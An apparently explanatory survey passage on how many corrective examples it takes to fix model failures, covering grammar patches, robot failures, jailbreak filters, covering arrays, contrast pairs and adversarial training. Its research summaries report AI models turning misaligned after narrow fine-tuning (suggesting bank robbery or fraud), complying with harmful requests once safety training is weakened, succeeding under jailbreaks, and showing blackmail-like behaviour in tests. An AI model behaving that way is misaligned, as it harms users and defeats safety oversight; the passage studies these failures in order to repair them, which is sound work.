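Repeating examples can improve generalization as well as encourage memorization. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), repeating selected mathematics problems during fine-tuning improved results on kinds of problems that were not in the training data. But this is weak evidence about the effect of repeating 20 failures 555 times each, because the models trained on a broad collection of problems and the benchmarks measured general ability.

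There is less evidence on reinforcement learning. Byrd and Lipton thought their findings should concern people who use importance weights in reinforcement learning, but they tested only classifiers. Panaganti and colleagues got gains by giving hard groups of problems extra weight, which suggests that weights can still have an effect, possibly because the model writes new answers in every round and so never finishes fitting a fixed set.

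Activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, are a modern counterpart to last-layer retraining. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports that larger models often needed fewer examples of the thing to detect, such as spam. The researchers also used another language model to write new examples based on one to ten real ones. Doubling the set with these examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, which exact copies would not be expected to do. Performance got worse when the set grew to ten or twenty times its original size, probably because the probes began learning the style of the generated text.

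## How many distinct examples were enough in experiments

Repeating the same 20 failures in training adds no new examples, so developers eventually have to collect or write more. Few studies have varied the number of distinct corrective examples and measured the results. Those that did report good repairs from as few as one example and incomplete repairs from about 3,000. These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how closely the test resembled the patch and what the model could already do before the patch.

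### What a quick recovery can show

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed a way to interpret such results. They started with language models that did well on an ordinary test but badly on a challenge set, a collection of examples written to expose one weakness. Then they fine-tuned the models on a small number of those examples and tested them on the rest.

If the challenge score quickly catches up with the ordinary score, the original training data probably lacked such cases, and the model could learn them easily. If the challenge score hardly improves, the weakness is probably in the model. Sometimes the ordinary score falls instead, which suggests that the new examples differ from the old data in another way, such as how people labelled them.

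One of the challenge sets attached the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to ordinary sentences, and fine-tuning closed the gap. But a model can close that gap by learning to ignore one phrase. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) made this objection in *Diversify Your Datasets* and found that a model fine-tuned on a challenge set could still fail on the same phenomenon when the test sentences came from a different distribution, for example with more complicated grammar. Some of their results contradicted the earlier ones. A model that recovers quickly on examples from the same source may therefore have learned only a surface fix.

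### Thirty sentences or three thousand

Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, tried three amounts of corrective data on nine weaknesses in grammar. They trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) from scratch on 100 million tokens of web text and tested it on BLiMP, a benchmark of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. The model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

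The model scored below 50%, the score expected from random guessing, on nine of the 67 kinds of pair. Its worst score, 20.9%, was on pairs like "Only the doctors whom Karla respects ever complain" and "The doctors whom only Karla respects ever complain". The first is correct because "ever" has to fall within the scope of "only". The model chose the wrong sentence in about four out of five of these pairs, so it was probably following a proxy rule, perhaps that "only" should be close to "ever".

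For each weakness, the researchers had a larger model write documents in many genres, each with a sentence that used the construction correctly. They replaced 1% of the training text with these documents, which contained about 3,000 target sentences, and trained a new model. They also tried 0.1% and 0.01%, or roughly 300 and 30 sentences. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for five of the nine weaknesses.

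| Construction | No added sentences | About 30 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ever" in the scope of "only" | 20.9 | 41.9 | 31.0 | 69.4 |
| "There is" with words such as "each" | 23.4 | 13.2 | 25.2 | 51.8 |
| "It's himself who Robert blamed" (not "who blamed Robert") | 37.2 | 72.3 | 71.3 | 78.9 |
| Keeping "which teenagers" together in a two-part question | 46.5 | 52.7 | 59.3 | 62.4 |
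| "The actresses who met Alice blamed themselves" (not "herself") | 49.0 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 46.0 |

With 3,000 sentences, eight of the nine scores improved, but only four ended up clearly better than guessing. Three stayed below 50%, and two reached only about 52%. A rise from 23.4% to 51.8% may mean that the model stopped following the proxy rule without learning the intended one.

Small differences in the table may be noise. As a control, Renduchintala and Bhatia trained a model with 1% unrelated synthetic text, and some of its scores moved by about ten points. Noise of that size could explain why 300 sentences sometimes did worse than 30, but it can't easily explain the jump from 37.2% to 72.3% after about 30 sentences with "himself".

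Ordinary data improved performance on that construction much less. A model of the same size trained on 10 billion tokens, a hundred times as many, scored 36.2%. Llama-3 70B, which has more than 500 times as many parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6%.

The test sentences were new but used the same constructions as the added ones, so the results cover one variant family at a time. Adding more distinct sentences also increased their share of the training text. Training made 20 passes over the data, so the 30 added sentences amounted to about 600 exposures in total. Average scores over the whole benchmark held steady or rose slightly, although targeting one construction sometimes worsened performance on another.

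### Diminishing returns from failed robot episodes

The gains were steadier in *FailPatch* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of robots. The researchers started with a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of two robot arms. It succeeded in 49.5% of attempts at four simulated tasks, such as stacking bowls and arranging coloured blocks. They recorded 50 successes and 50 failures on each task. They left the model unchanged and trained an add-on with 0.52% as many parameters, which can adjust the model's internal state just before it produces a movement.

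A failed attempt doesn't show what the robot should have done, so Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 examine the images and mark where each attempt first went wrong. Training then pushed the internal states from that point onward toward similar states from successful attempts. The add-on learned which movements to make from separate demonstrations of each task, which the model had already been trained on.

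The average success rate rose from 49.25% with no failures per task to 53.0% with 10, 58.5% with 30 and 60.5% with the full set of 50. Each rate comes from 400 attempts and has a margin of error of nearly five points, so the last 20 failures may have added more than two points or nothing. The 9.25-point gain from the first 30 is unlikely to be due to chance.

A failed episode is also a much larger unit than a sentence. The longer tasks allow up to 24 successive groups of movements, and the add-on learns from each group separately. Thirty failed episodes could therefore supply about 700 groups to learn from, some from before the failure began and some from after.

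These tests used the same tasks with objects in new positions. The researchers tested only the version trained on all 50 failures in altered scenes, which had unfamiliar textures, clutter, different lighting and a lower table. Success in those scenes rose from 28.0% to 37.5%. Fine-tuning the whole model on the old demonstrations, without any failures, raised it to 32.75%, so some of the improvement may not have come from training on the failures.

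The results depended heavily on how the researchers used the failures. When they fine-tuned on the same demonstrations and recorded attempts but labelled every movement in a failed attempt as part of a failure, the success rate dropped to 40.75%, well below its starting level. Most movements before the mistake were fine but got labelled as bad anyway.

### When more failures stopped helping

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *PROBELLM* that the benefit of adding examples peaked. Their tool searches for questions that a language model gets wrong. It starts from existing benchmarks, writes questions on other topics or close variants of questions already tried, and uses code and web searches to work out the correct answers. The researchers trained two models on the failures, mixing in questions the models had answered correctly so that they would not forget how to answer them.

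Scores on other failures found by the tool rose until the training set reached 150 to 200 questions, then fell slightly. The best training sets included questions the models had got right, so they contained fewer than 150 to 200 failures. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger sets concentrated too much on narrow groups of similar mistakes. Scores on ordinary benchmark questions remained stable.

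The same tool produced the training data and the test, so the two were similar. If a training question and a test question were variants of the same original, some of the gain could come from near copies. Wrong answers in the training data are another possible reason for the fall. Human reviewers judged about 94% of the tool's answers correct, and when the tool is wrong, a model that answers correctly is counted as failing. A collection of failures will therefore contain a higher proportion of wrong answers than the tool's output as a whole, and training on them teaches the model mistakes.

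### Writing variants of one observed failure

Sometimes developers have only one report of a failure. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied this situation for jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*. For each jailbreak strategy, they gave a language model one observed example and had it write 1,000 variants. They trained a filter on the variants to check requests before they reach the main model.

After seeing one example of each strategy, the filter cut the success rate of new attempts with the same strategies by 99.6% and of attempts with altered versions by 93.6%. Both results are impressive for so few examples, but 6.4% of previously successful attempts still got through with the altered versions, 16 times the 0.4% with the original strategies.

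Both the number of variants and the quality of the model that wrote them mattered. The effect of quality makes sense because the model had to supply everything in the variants beyond the one observed example. A model that misunderstands why an example is a failure could repeat that mistake across 1,000 variants.

The filter didn't change the main model, so any request that slipped past it would get the same response as before. The study therefore gives a good estimate of how much data it takes to recognize a known kind of input, which is easier than changing how a model behaves. Recognition can be enough when the right response is always to block the request. It would help little with a model that denies correct sums, because a filter could flag the question but couldn't answer it.

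### Emergent misalignment and its quick reversal

Emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training data to unrelated situations, seemed unusually easy to repair. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect by training on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning also caused misalignment, although a reward contains far less information than a written answer.

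To find out why, the researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. One pattern that had strengthened seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed the misbehaviour. The fine-tuning seems to have changed which character the model played, while leaving its ability to behave well largely intact.

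Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove all the misalignment that the researchers measured in a model trained on insecure code. Wang and colleagues report that even harmless data unrelated to alignment can have this effect.

They measured misalignment with 44 questions and counted only answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. An answer in which the model wished for more power didn't count. A model could therefore score zero and still have other changes that might take longer to reverse. The earlier experiments with Python cues are a reason for caution, because some misalignment remained after 10,000 ordinary conversations.

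### The length of the answers

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a simpler reason to distrust a fast recovery. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. At regular intervals, they asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model judge the answers.

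Training on risky advice made the model misaligned, and just 40 safe examples sharply reduced its rate of misalignment. The model stayed aligned when the researchers tried to misalign it again.

Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so they rebuilt the safe data to make each answer about as long as its risky counterpart and repeated the training. This time the realigned model could become misaligned again. According to the abstract, the rapid recovery also largely disappeared, but the paper doesn't report how many examples recovery took with the matched data. The evidence that length explained the immunity is therefore clearer than the evidence that it explained the speed of recovery.

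Rao and colleagues used a different model and different data from OpenAI's researchers, so their result doesn't overturn the figure of 200 examples. But it does mean that the number of examples needed for recovery can depend on an irrelevant feature of those examples, such as length. Developers should watch for this, because carefully written answers tend to be longer than the bad ones they replace. A simple precaution is to match the lengths, or at least to check whether the patch still works when the model has to answer briefly.

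### A patch with one example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) claim that a single example can restore the safety training a model lost during fine-tuning, the smallest number of any study here. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 1.5% of 330 harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, it complied with 95.5%. The researchers then trained it ten times on one example, in which a user asks how to get around security checks and the assistant declines, and it complied with none of the 330 requests.

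Two other models also recovered. Mistral 7B rose from 23.6% to 98.5%, then fell to 16.4%, and Qwen2.5 7B rose from 12.1% to 98.8%, then fell to 10.0%. The models kept what they had learned in fine-tuning for ordinary tasks, such as writing database queries. The researchers used ten examples for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least that many.

The researchers used an algorithm to choose the example from a pool of 256 refusals. It searched for the one that would bring the model's responses to harmful requests closest to those of the original, safe model without harming its performance on other tasks. Most of the effect didn't depend on this search. When the researchers tried single examples from 11 categories of harm on Llama-2, compliance fell from 95.2% to between 0.6% and 16.4%, depending on the category. Three general refusals brought it to 0.3% or less.

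The test requests covered many subjects that the patch did not mention, so by that standard the fix was general. But they all called for a refusal, so a model that refused anything alarming would also have scored perfectly. The tests of usefulness covered mathematics, database queries, summaries and general knowledge, and did not focus on harmless requests that sound dangerous. All three open models complied less often after the patch than before the damage, which suggests that the patch may have made them somewhat more inclined to refuse in general. In a related experiment, the researchers shifted the models' weights directly in the direction of refusal, and shifting them too far made a model reject harmless requests.

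Zhang and colleagues also examined why one example was enough by comparing the gradient from a general refusal with the average gradient from the whole set. The two pointed in much the same directions, with an overlap of 0.75 to 0.94 out of 1. Adding more refusals brought little further safety and noticeably reduced performance on the ordinary task. That drop is less surprising given that the patch contained only refusals (α was 100%), so each extra example added to the pressure to refuse, with no ordinary-task examples to balance it.

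All of these models had learned to refuse harmful requests before fine-tuning weakened that behavior. The result is strong evidence that one example can restore a learned behavior, but it provides little evidence about teaching a model a rule it has never followed. The refusals were also easy to weaken. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1 on database queries alone raised its compliance with harmful requests from 1.5% to 18.5%. Refusals that ten training steps can restore may therefore not survive the next round of fine-tuning.

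### Did the model already have the right behaviour?

Most of the small example counts come from models that could already do the right thing. The refusing models had done so before, and GPT-4o had behaved well until its fine-tuning. The robot succeeded in half its attempts, and the patch steered it toward internal states from those successes. Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with eight attempts per question, so their models could improve directly only on questions they sometimes got right.

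The grammar experiments are a partial exception, since each model was trained from scratch. Even there, the ordinary text may have supplied most of what the model needed. Renduchintala and Bhatia cite earlier work in which models learned a rare construction from more common, related ones, which could be why 30 sentences were enough for "himself". This doesn't explain why 3,000 weren't enough for "themselves". The researchers suspect that rule is harder because "themselves" is far from the noun it refers to and there is a misleading noun nearby.

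When a model lacks the knowledge it needs, it may not even learn the examples in the patch. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, fine-tuned language models on ten datasets until the loss stopped improving, then tested them on the same training data. On average, the models had failed to learn 15.3% of the examples. An example counted as unlearned if the model failed all five attempts at a multiple-choice version of it. The training format was different, so the true figure may be lower, but the failures persisted across random seeds.

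Xue and colleagues list five causes: missing background knowledge, conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining, contradictions within the new data, forgetting of earlier examples as training goes on, and too little training on rare or complicated patterns. More corrective examples would address the last cause most directly. For missing knowledge, the researchers instead collect about 20 background documents on each unfamiliar subject and continue pretraining on a mixture of 20% those documents and 80% general text.

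Before writing a patch, developers can check whether the model already sometimes behaves correctly by giving it the failing input many times and in several wordings. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted a sum under some wordings and rejected it under others, so it could evidently do the arithmetic, and a small patch would have a reasonable chance of working. If a model fails under every wording, the developer will probably need more examples, background material or a different model.

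None of these studies was designed to test whether this check predicts the size of a successful patch, and at least one case doesn't fit. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved properly in most of the blackmail and similar tests before any patch, yet about 10,000 demonstrations close to those tests helped far less than the 3 million tokens of advice. Having the behaviour available seems to make a small patch possible, but the examples still have to elicit it.

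| Study | Failure | Corrective examples tried | Result | How far the test was from the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renduchintala and Bhatia | Nine weaknesses in grammar | About 30, 300 and 3,000 sentences for each | Eight improved with 3,000; three stayed below chance | New sentences, same construction |
| Yu and colleagues | Failed robot tasks | 0, 10, 30 and 50 failed episodes per task | 49.25%, 53.0%, 58.5% and 60.5% success | Same tasks, new positions; altered scenes only for 50 |
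| Huang and colleagues | Wrong answers to benchmark-style questions | Various totals, including questions answered correctly | Best at 150 to 200, then a slight fall | Other failures found by the same tool |
| Peng and colleagues (2024) | Jailbreaks | One per strategy, plus 1,000 generated variants | Success cut by 99.6%, or 93.6% for altered strategies | Same strategies and altered ones; separate filter |
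| Wang and colleagues | Emergent misalignment from insecure code | 200 harmless examples | No measured misalignment | 44 questions on unrelated subjects |
| Rao and colleagues | Emergent misalignment from risky financial advice | 40 safe examples | Sharp fall, but sensitive to answer length | Eight questions on unrelated subjects |
| Zhang and colleagues | Lost refusals | One refusal, shown ten times | 95.5% compliance cut to 0% in Llama-3.1 | Many subjects, same required response |

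## Choosing variants that cover the failure

Developers who can make a few hundred corrective examples still have to decide which variant families to cover. Software testers have long faced a similar choice because they can run only a few of the possible tests. Their methods help with planning a patch, though a good set of tests doesn't always make a good training set.

### Describing a failure by its factors

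A factor is a feature of the input that can vary. The appliance company's message sorter misses hazards that customers describe without words like "smoke" or "fire". Its developers might list ten factors, with two values each:

| | Factor | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Type of hazard | heat | electric shock |
| B | Language | English | Spanish |
| C | Format | chat | email |
| D | Length | short | long |
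| E | Tone | calm | angry |
| F | Position of the key sentence | start | end |
| G | Refund request | no | yes |
| H | Photo attached | no | yes |
| I | Writer | owner | relative |
| J | Tool for looking up orders | absent | available |

These factors already give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. With three values each, they would give 59,049.

The developers also need a description of the failure that doesn't depend on the case where they first saw it. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) gives an example from a test of AI agents that use apps. An agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers, but it read only the first page of results and missed one. Later it accepted only two of ten qualifying payment requests on Venmo, for the same reason. The paper's system, Forge, filed both under "incomplete paginated search".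 A developer who had filed the first failure as a problem with music apps would probably have written variants about music.

### Covering every pair with six messages

A covering array of strength t is a table with a row for each test and a column for each factor, in which every combination of values for any t factors appears in at least one row. For ten factors with two values each, the smallest array has 6 rows to cover every pair of factors, 12 for triples and 24 for sets of four, according to *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011).

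Their recipe for six rows starts with a row of 0s. Below it, each column gets three 1s and two 0s, and there are exactly ten ways to arrange them:

| Row | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
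| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Row 4, for instance, is a long, angry chat message in English. The owner starts by reporting an electric shock, then demands a refund and attaches a photo. The sorter has its order-lookup tool.

Any two columns of the array contain all four combinations of 0 and 1. Row 1 has 0 in both. Each column has three 1s in the other five rows, and two sets of three can't fit into five rows without overlapping, so at least one row has 1 in both. The two columns differ but have the same number of 1s, so each has a 1 in some row where the other has a 0.

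Six rows can't cover every three-way combination of values. Ten two-valued factors form 120 triples with eight combinations each, or 960 in total. Each row contains 120 of them, so six rows contain at most 720.

Small arrays are most useful when each row takes a lot of work, such as when a person has to write or judge every message. If developers can use more messages, they can choose each factor's value at random. There are 180 pair combinations, and each one has a (3/4)ⁿ chance of being absent from n random messages. So 29 messages are enough for at least a 95% chance of covering every pair, and the same reasoning gives 74 for every triple. The developers should draw the values first and then write messages to match, because a person or model asked for "varied" messages may keep returning to the same few combinations.

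### How many factors real faults involve

Covering pairs or triples of factors makes sense only if most failures depend on few factors. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) checked this for ordinary software by counting how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier records from medical devices, a web browser and a web server. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei added two more systems in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010). The table gives the percentage of failures triggered by at most the stated number of factors.

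| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA data system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Testing all pairs of factors would have found nearly every medical-device failure but only about half of those in the collision-avoidance software, where researchers had planted the faults. The medical figures come from the 109 of 342 recalls whose records had enough detail. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance, and warns that even this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

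It is less clear whether the pattern holds for neural networks. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that it may arise in software because few branches depend on many variables. Among 7,685 branching statements in aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 98% on three or fewer. A neural network has no such branches, and a single output can depend slightly on hundreds of features. Models can also give different answers to the same question, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with some sums, so a single trial may miss a failure. Developers who test a model with a covering array should run each row several times and treat the pattern as a working assumption.

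### When a network learns the remaining combinations

If a software fault depends on two factors, a covering array of strength 2 will trigger it in at least one test. A programmer can then find the faulty line and correct it for every input. In training, the array guarantees only that the data contain every pair of factor values. Training has no step equivalent to correcting the line, and a network could memorize the six messages.

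Sometimes it is enough to cover every pair of choices without covering every full combination. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, trained a simulated robot to put one of four objects in one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks. When they trained it on 16 tasks that included every pair of choices exactly once, it succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the other 48. Training on all 64 tasks gave an overall success rate of 78.6%.

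After training on four tasks that together included each object, container and button once, the robot succeeded in only 0.4% of attempts at other combinations. One extra demonstration of each of the 64 tasks raised that to 54.7%. The robot had then seen every task, so the gain doesn't measure generalization, but it suggests that the robot already had the necessary skills and had trouble matching them to new instructions.

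When the right action depends on a combination of factors, the training data needs to cover more of the possible combinations. In another task, the robot had to put two objects in different containers, but its instructions named only the second container, so it had to avoid that container when placing the first object. Wang and colleagues kept the number of training tasks the same but included fewer pairings of first object and second container, and the robot put both objects in the same container more often. The right action for the message sorter similarly depends on both product and symptom, since a hot kettle is normal but a hot phone charger may be dangerous. Its developers should cover combinations of product and symptom thoroughly, but can probably include less variation in tone and format.

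In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained image generators from scratch on simple pictures of coloured shapes, leaving out some pairings of colour and shape. They varied the number of pairings and the number of pictures separately. With the total number of pictures fixed, training on more pairings improved accuracy on the missing ones, even though each pairing then had fewer pictures. Adding pictures of the same pairings gave no consistent gain. With about 15,000 pictures, accuracy on missing pairings was near 40% when each shape appeared in two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four colours, and 100% with six or more.

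In theory, two colours per shape can be enough. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proves that a linear classifier can correctly classify every unseen pairing after training on two combinations per value, if the model that supplies its inputs represents the two factors separately. The image generators had to learn their own representations, which may be why they needed more combinations. Language models have usually seen many subjects in many languages during pretraining, so patching a language model may take fewer combinations than the generators needed.

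Some factors don't recombine well even with good coverage. When Sethi and colleagues asked for unseen combinations of shape and number of objects, the generators drew the right shape only 10.0% of the time after training on 75% of the combinations, no better than after training on 25%. In most of the failed pictures, objects touched and merged. *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel* (2026) also reports that robot models generalize across some factors, such as the direction of shadows, but not others. Developers can test whether a factor recombines well by leaving a few of its combinations out of a small training run.

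Covering a range well also does little to help a model with values outside it. Generators trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels could usually draw ones with radii up to 24, but failed at 27 and above. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 pictures made no clear difference. Similarly, a gas leak may fall outside the range of a patch about heat and electric shocks, however many languages and formats the patch covers.

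An unseen combination can also be equivalent to one in the training data. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to apply several functions in a row to a string of letters, such as sorting the letters and then keeping only the vowels. Different sequences of functions sometimes gave the same result. Accuracy on new sequences was 70% when each had an equivalent sequence in the training data, and 4% when none did.

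In another experiment, the functions were arbitrary substitutions of letters, so no two sequences were equivalent. The researchers trained models on 80% of the possible sequences. Models that gave only the final answer got none of the remaining sequences right, even though the training data for the longer sequences almost certainly included every pair of functions. Models that learned to write out each intermediate result were nearly perfect. So corrective examples for a task with several steps should probably show the steps. Showing steps may also partly explain why replies with ethical reasoning worked better for Claude Sonnet 4 than plain refusals, though those experiments didn't test this.

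Even models that showed their steps did worse when functions appeared in different positions in training and testing. The six-row array is somewhat uneven, since any two of its columns match in either two or four rows. An orthogonal array avoids this because every combination of values in any two columns appears equally often. Random values come close to this balance in a large enough set. The 16 robot tasks formed an orthogonal array.

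### Contrast pairs

Since the sorter could fit a patch of nothing but hazard reports by forwarding every message, the patch also needs messages that belong in the routine queue, preferably ones that closely resemble the hazard reports. A contrast pair is two nearly identical inputs with different right answers:

- "The charger left a brown mark on the table." (safety team)
- "The charger arrived with a brown mark on the box." (routine queue)

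The messages share most of their words, so the sorter can't tell them apart by the product or by "brown mark" and has to use what differs between them.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) collected such pairs on a large scale in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid people to turn positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, changing as little else as possible. They did the same with pairs of sentences in a test of logical inference. Classifiers trained on only the original texts or only the edited ones did badly on the other set, while classifiers trained on both did well on both.

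However, the two test sets came from the same process as the training data. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2022) examined why results on other data had been mixed. They found that the features people edit are usually sound to rely on, but that training on the pairs can keep a model from learning other sound features that nobody edited, and can strengthen proxies already in the data. They concluded that the edits were too narrow. If every pair for the sorter differed only in the phrases "left" and "arrived with", the sorter might learn those two phrases and ignore other signs of danger. Different pairs should therefore change different things, such as the symptom, the product, when the problem occurred or whether anyone was near it.

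Yuan and Qian use contrast as one part of a broader recipe. Forge turns each failure into four kinds of new example. In one case, it asked a model for the actor who played Marty McFly and had co-hosted a particular awards ceremony. The model answered "Michael J. Fox", but the answer key had his full name, "Michael Andrew Fox". Forge then produced the following:

- A positive example keeps the requirement and changes the setting. It asked for the full name of another actor, Willard Carroll Smith II.
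- A negative example is a case where the correction would be wrong. It asked for the professional name of the actress born Caryn Elaine Johnson, which is Whoopi Goldberg.
- A boundary example changes the one condition that decides the answer. It kept the clues about Fox but asked for his professional name, so "Michael J. Fox" became correct.
- A stress example adds distractions. It asked for the full name of the musician Prince among articles about other people called Prince.

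Forge mainly uses these examples to revise a model's prompt, leaving its weights unchanged. Revising prompts without new examples scored an average of 64.17% across eight benchmarks. Adding examples based on randomly chosen training items lowered the score to 62.38%, so extra data alone didn't help. Basing the examples on recorded failures raised it to 68.24%, and using the four kinds raised it to 72.18%. Yuan and Qian didn't test the four kinds separately, so it's unclear whether all of them are necessary.

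They also trained a model's weights by reinforcement learning on three of the benchmarks, with and without Forge's examples. Adding the examples raised scores by 4 to 8 percentage points. This is better evidence for patches, but they didn't compare against training with the same number of ordinary extra examples.

Generated variants need checking. A second model reviewed Forge's proposals and rejected 25 of them for poor quality across four benchmarks. Eighteen had problems such as wrong answers or incomplete evidence, and nine of those had also strayed from the intended failure or kind of example. Straying was the only problem with the other seven.

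### A data plan for the message sorter

Suppose the company decides to write 600 corrective messages for the sorter. The developers first decide which variant families to train on and which to hold out:

| Factor | Train on | Hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Type of hazard | overheating, electric shock, water near wiring, broken glass, unexpected movement | gas leaks, appliances tipping over |
| Language | English, Spanish | Polish |
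| Format | chat, email | transcribed phone calls |

They then write 120 messages for each of the five training hazards, divided equally among the four kinds. Forge also cycles through the kinds evenly, although nobody has shown that an even split is best.

| Kind | Example for overheating | Right queue | Messages in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | "The plug on my lamp is too hot to touch." | safety | 150 |
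| Negative | "The smoke-grey kettle doesn't match my toaster." | routine | 150 |
| Boundary | "The hob was warm just after I used it." / "The hob was warm, and I hadn't used it." | routine / safety | 150 (75 pairs) |
| Stress | A long complaint about a late delivery mentions a hot cable in one clause; another praises a working fire alarm | safety / routine | 150 (75 of each) |

None of the hazard messages contains an alarm word, while all the negative examples and the routine stress examples do. Each queue gets 300 messages, so forwarding everything would get half the patch wrong.

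For each message, or each boundary pair, the developers draw the other nine factors from the earlier list at random. The 60 messages for each hazard in each queue then almost certainly include every pair of values of those factors. Both queues need this variety because if all the angry messages were hazards, the sorter could learn to forward angry messages. The developers cover products more deliberately, including both normal and dangerous heat for kettles, chargers and hobs.

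The 600-message patch makes up 10% of training when mixed with 5,400 ordinary messages that contain no distinguishing cases. The share of distinguishing cases, α, is 8.75% (525 out of 6,000), because the old alarm-word rule already gets the patch's 75 routine boundary messages right. Two of the maze games needed a similar share, but the sorter may need more or less.

Before training, the developers check whether the finished messages match the plan. *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues) describes a tool for this called GoalCover. It helps a developer break a goal into subgoals, then uses a language model to score every training example against each one. When the researchers deliberately damaged data for particular subgoals, scores for those subgoals fell by 25.6% on average, compared with 2.1% for the others. In a financial summarization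 task, training on data filtered with the tool raised the average quality score from 3.77 to 4.12 out of 5, and adding examples written for the subgoals raised it to 4.20. A check like this would show the sorter's developers that they had written few messages about broken glass. It would be less likely to reveal a type of hazard that nobody had thought to list.

The held-out families need harmless messages too, such as "The hob runs on bottled gas" alongside "I can smell gas when the hob is off". They should share no telltale phrases with the training messages, so a freezer with a hot cable would be a poor choice. The developers write these messages before they see how the patched sorter performs, and don't show them to anyone writing the training data.

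## Training against an opponent that searches for new failures

A written data plan covers only the kinds of failure that its developers thought of. Adversarial training uses an opponent, usually a program but sometimes a person, to look for the others. It works in a loop:

1. The opponent searches for inputs that the current model gets wrong.
2. A person or a fixed rule confirms that each one is a real failure and supplies the right answer.
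3. The developers train the model on those failures, mixed with ordinary data.
4. The opponent starts again on the patched model.

An opponent that searches for new failures is a hard test of a patch because it picks its cases after the patch is finished and keeps the ones that cause failures. If the message sorter had only learned a longer list of alarm words, an opponent that kept rewording hazard reports would probably soon find wording outside the list. Training the sorter this way is awkward, because a reworded message may no longer describe a hazard. In the board game Go, the rules determine who won, so researchers can run the whole process automatically.

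### The ring that KataGo misjudged

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo, an open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself, which is called self-play. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and the number of search steps is its "visits". At 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players.

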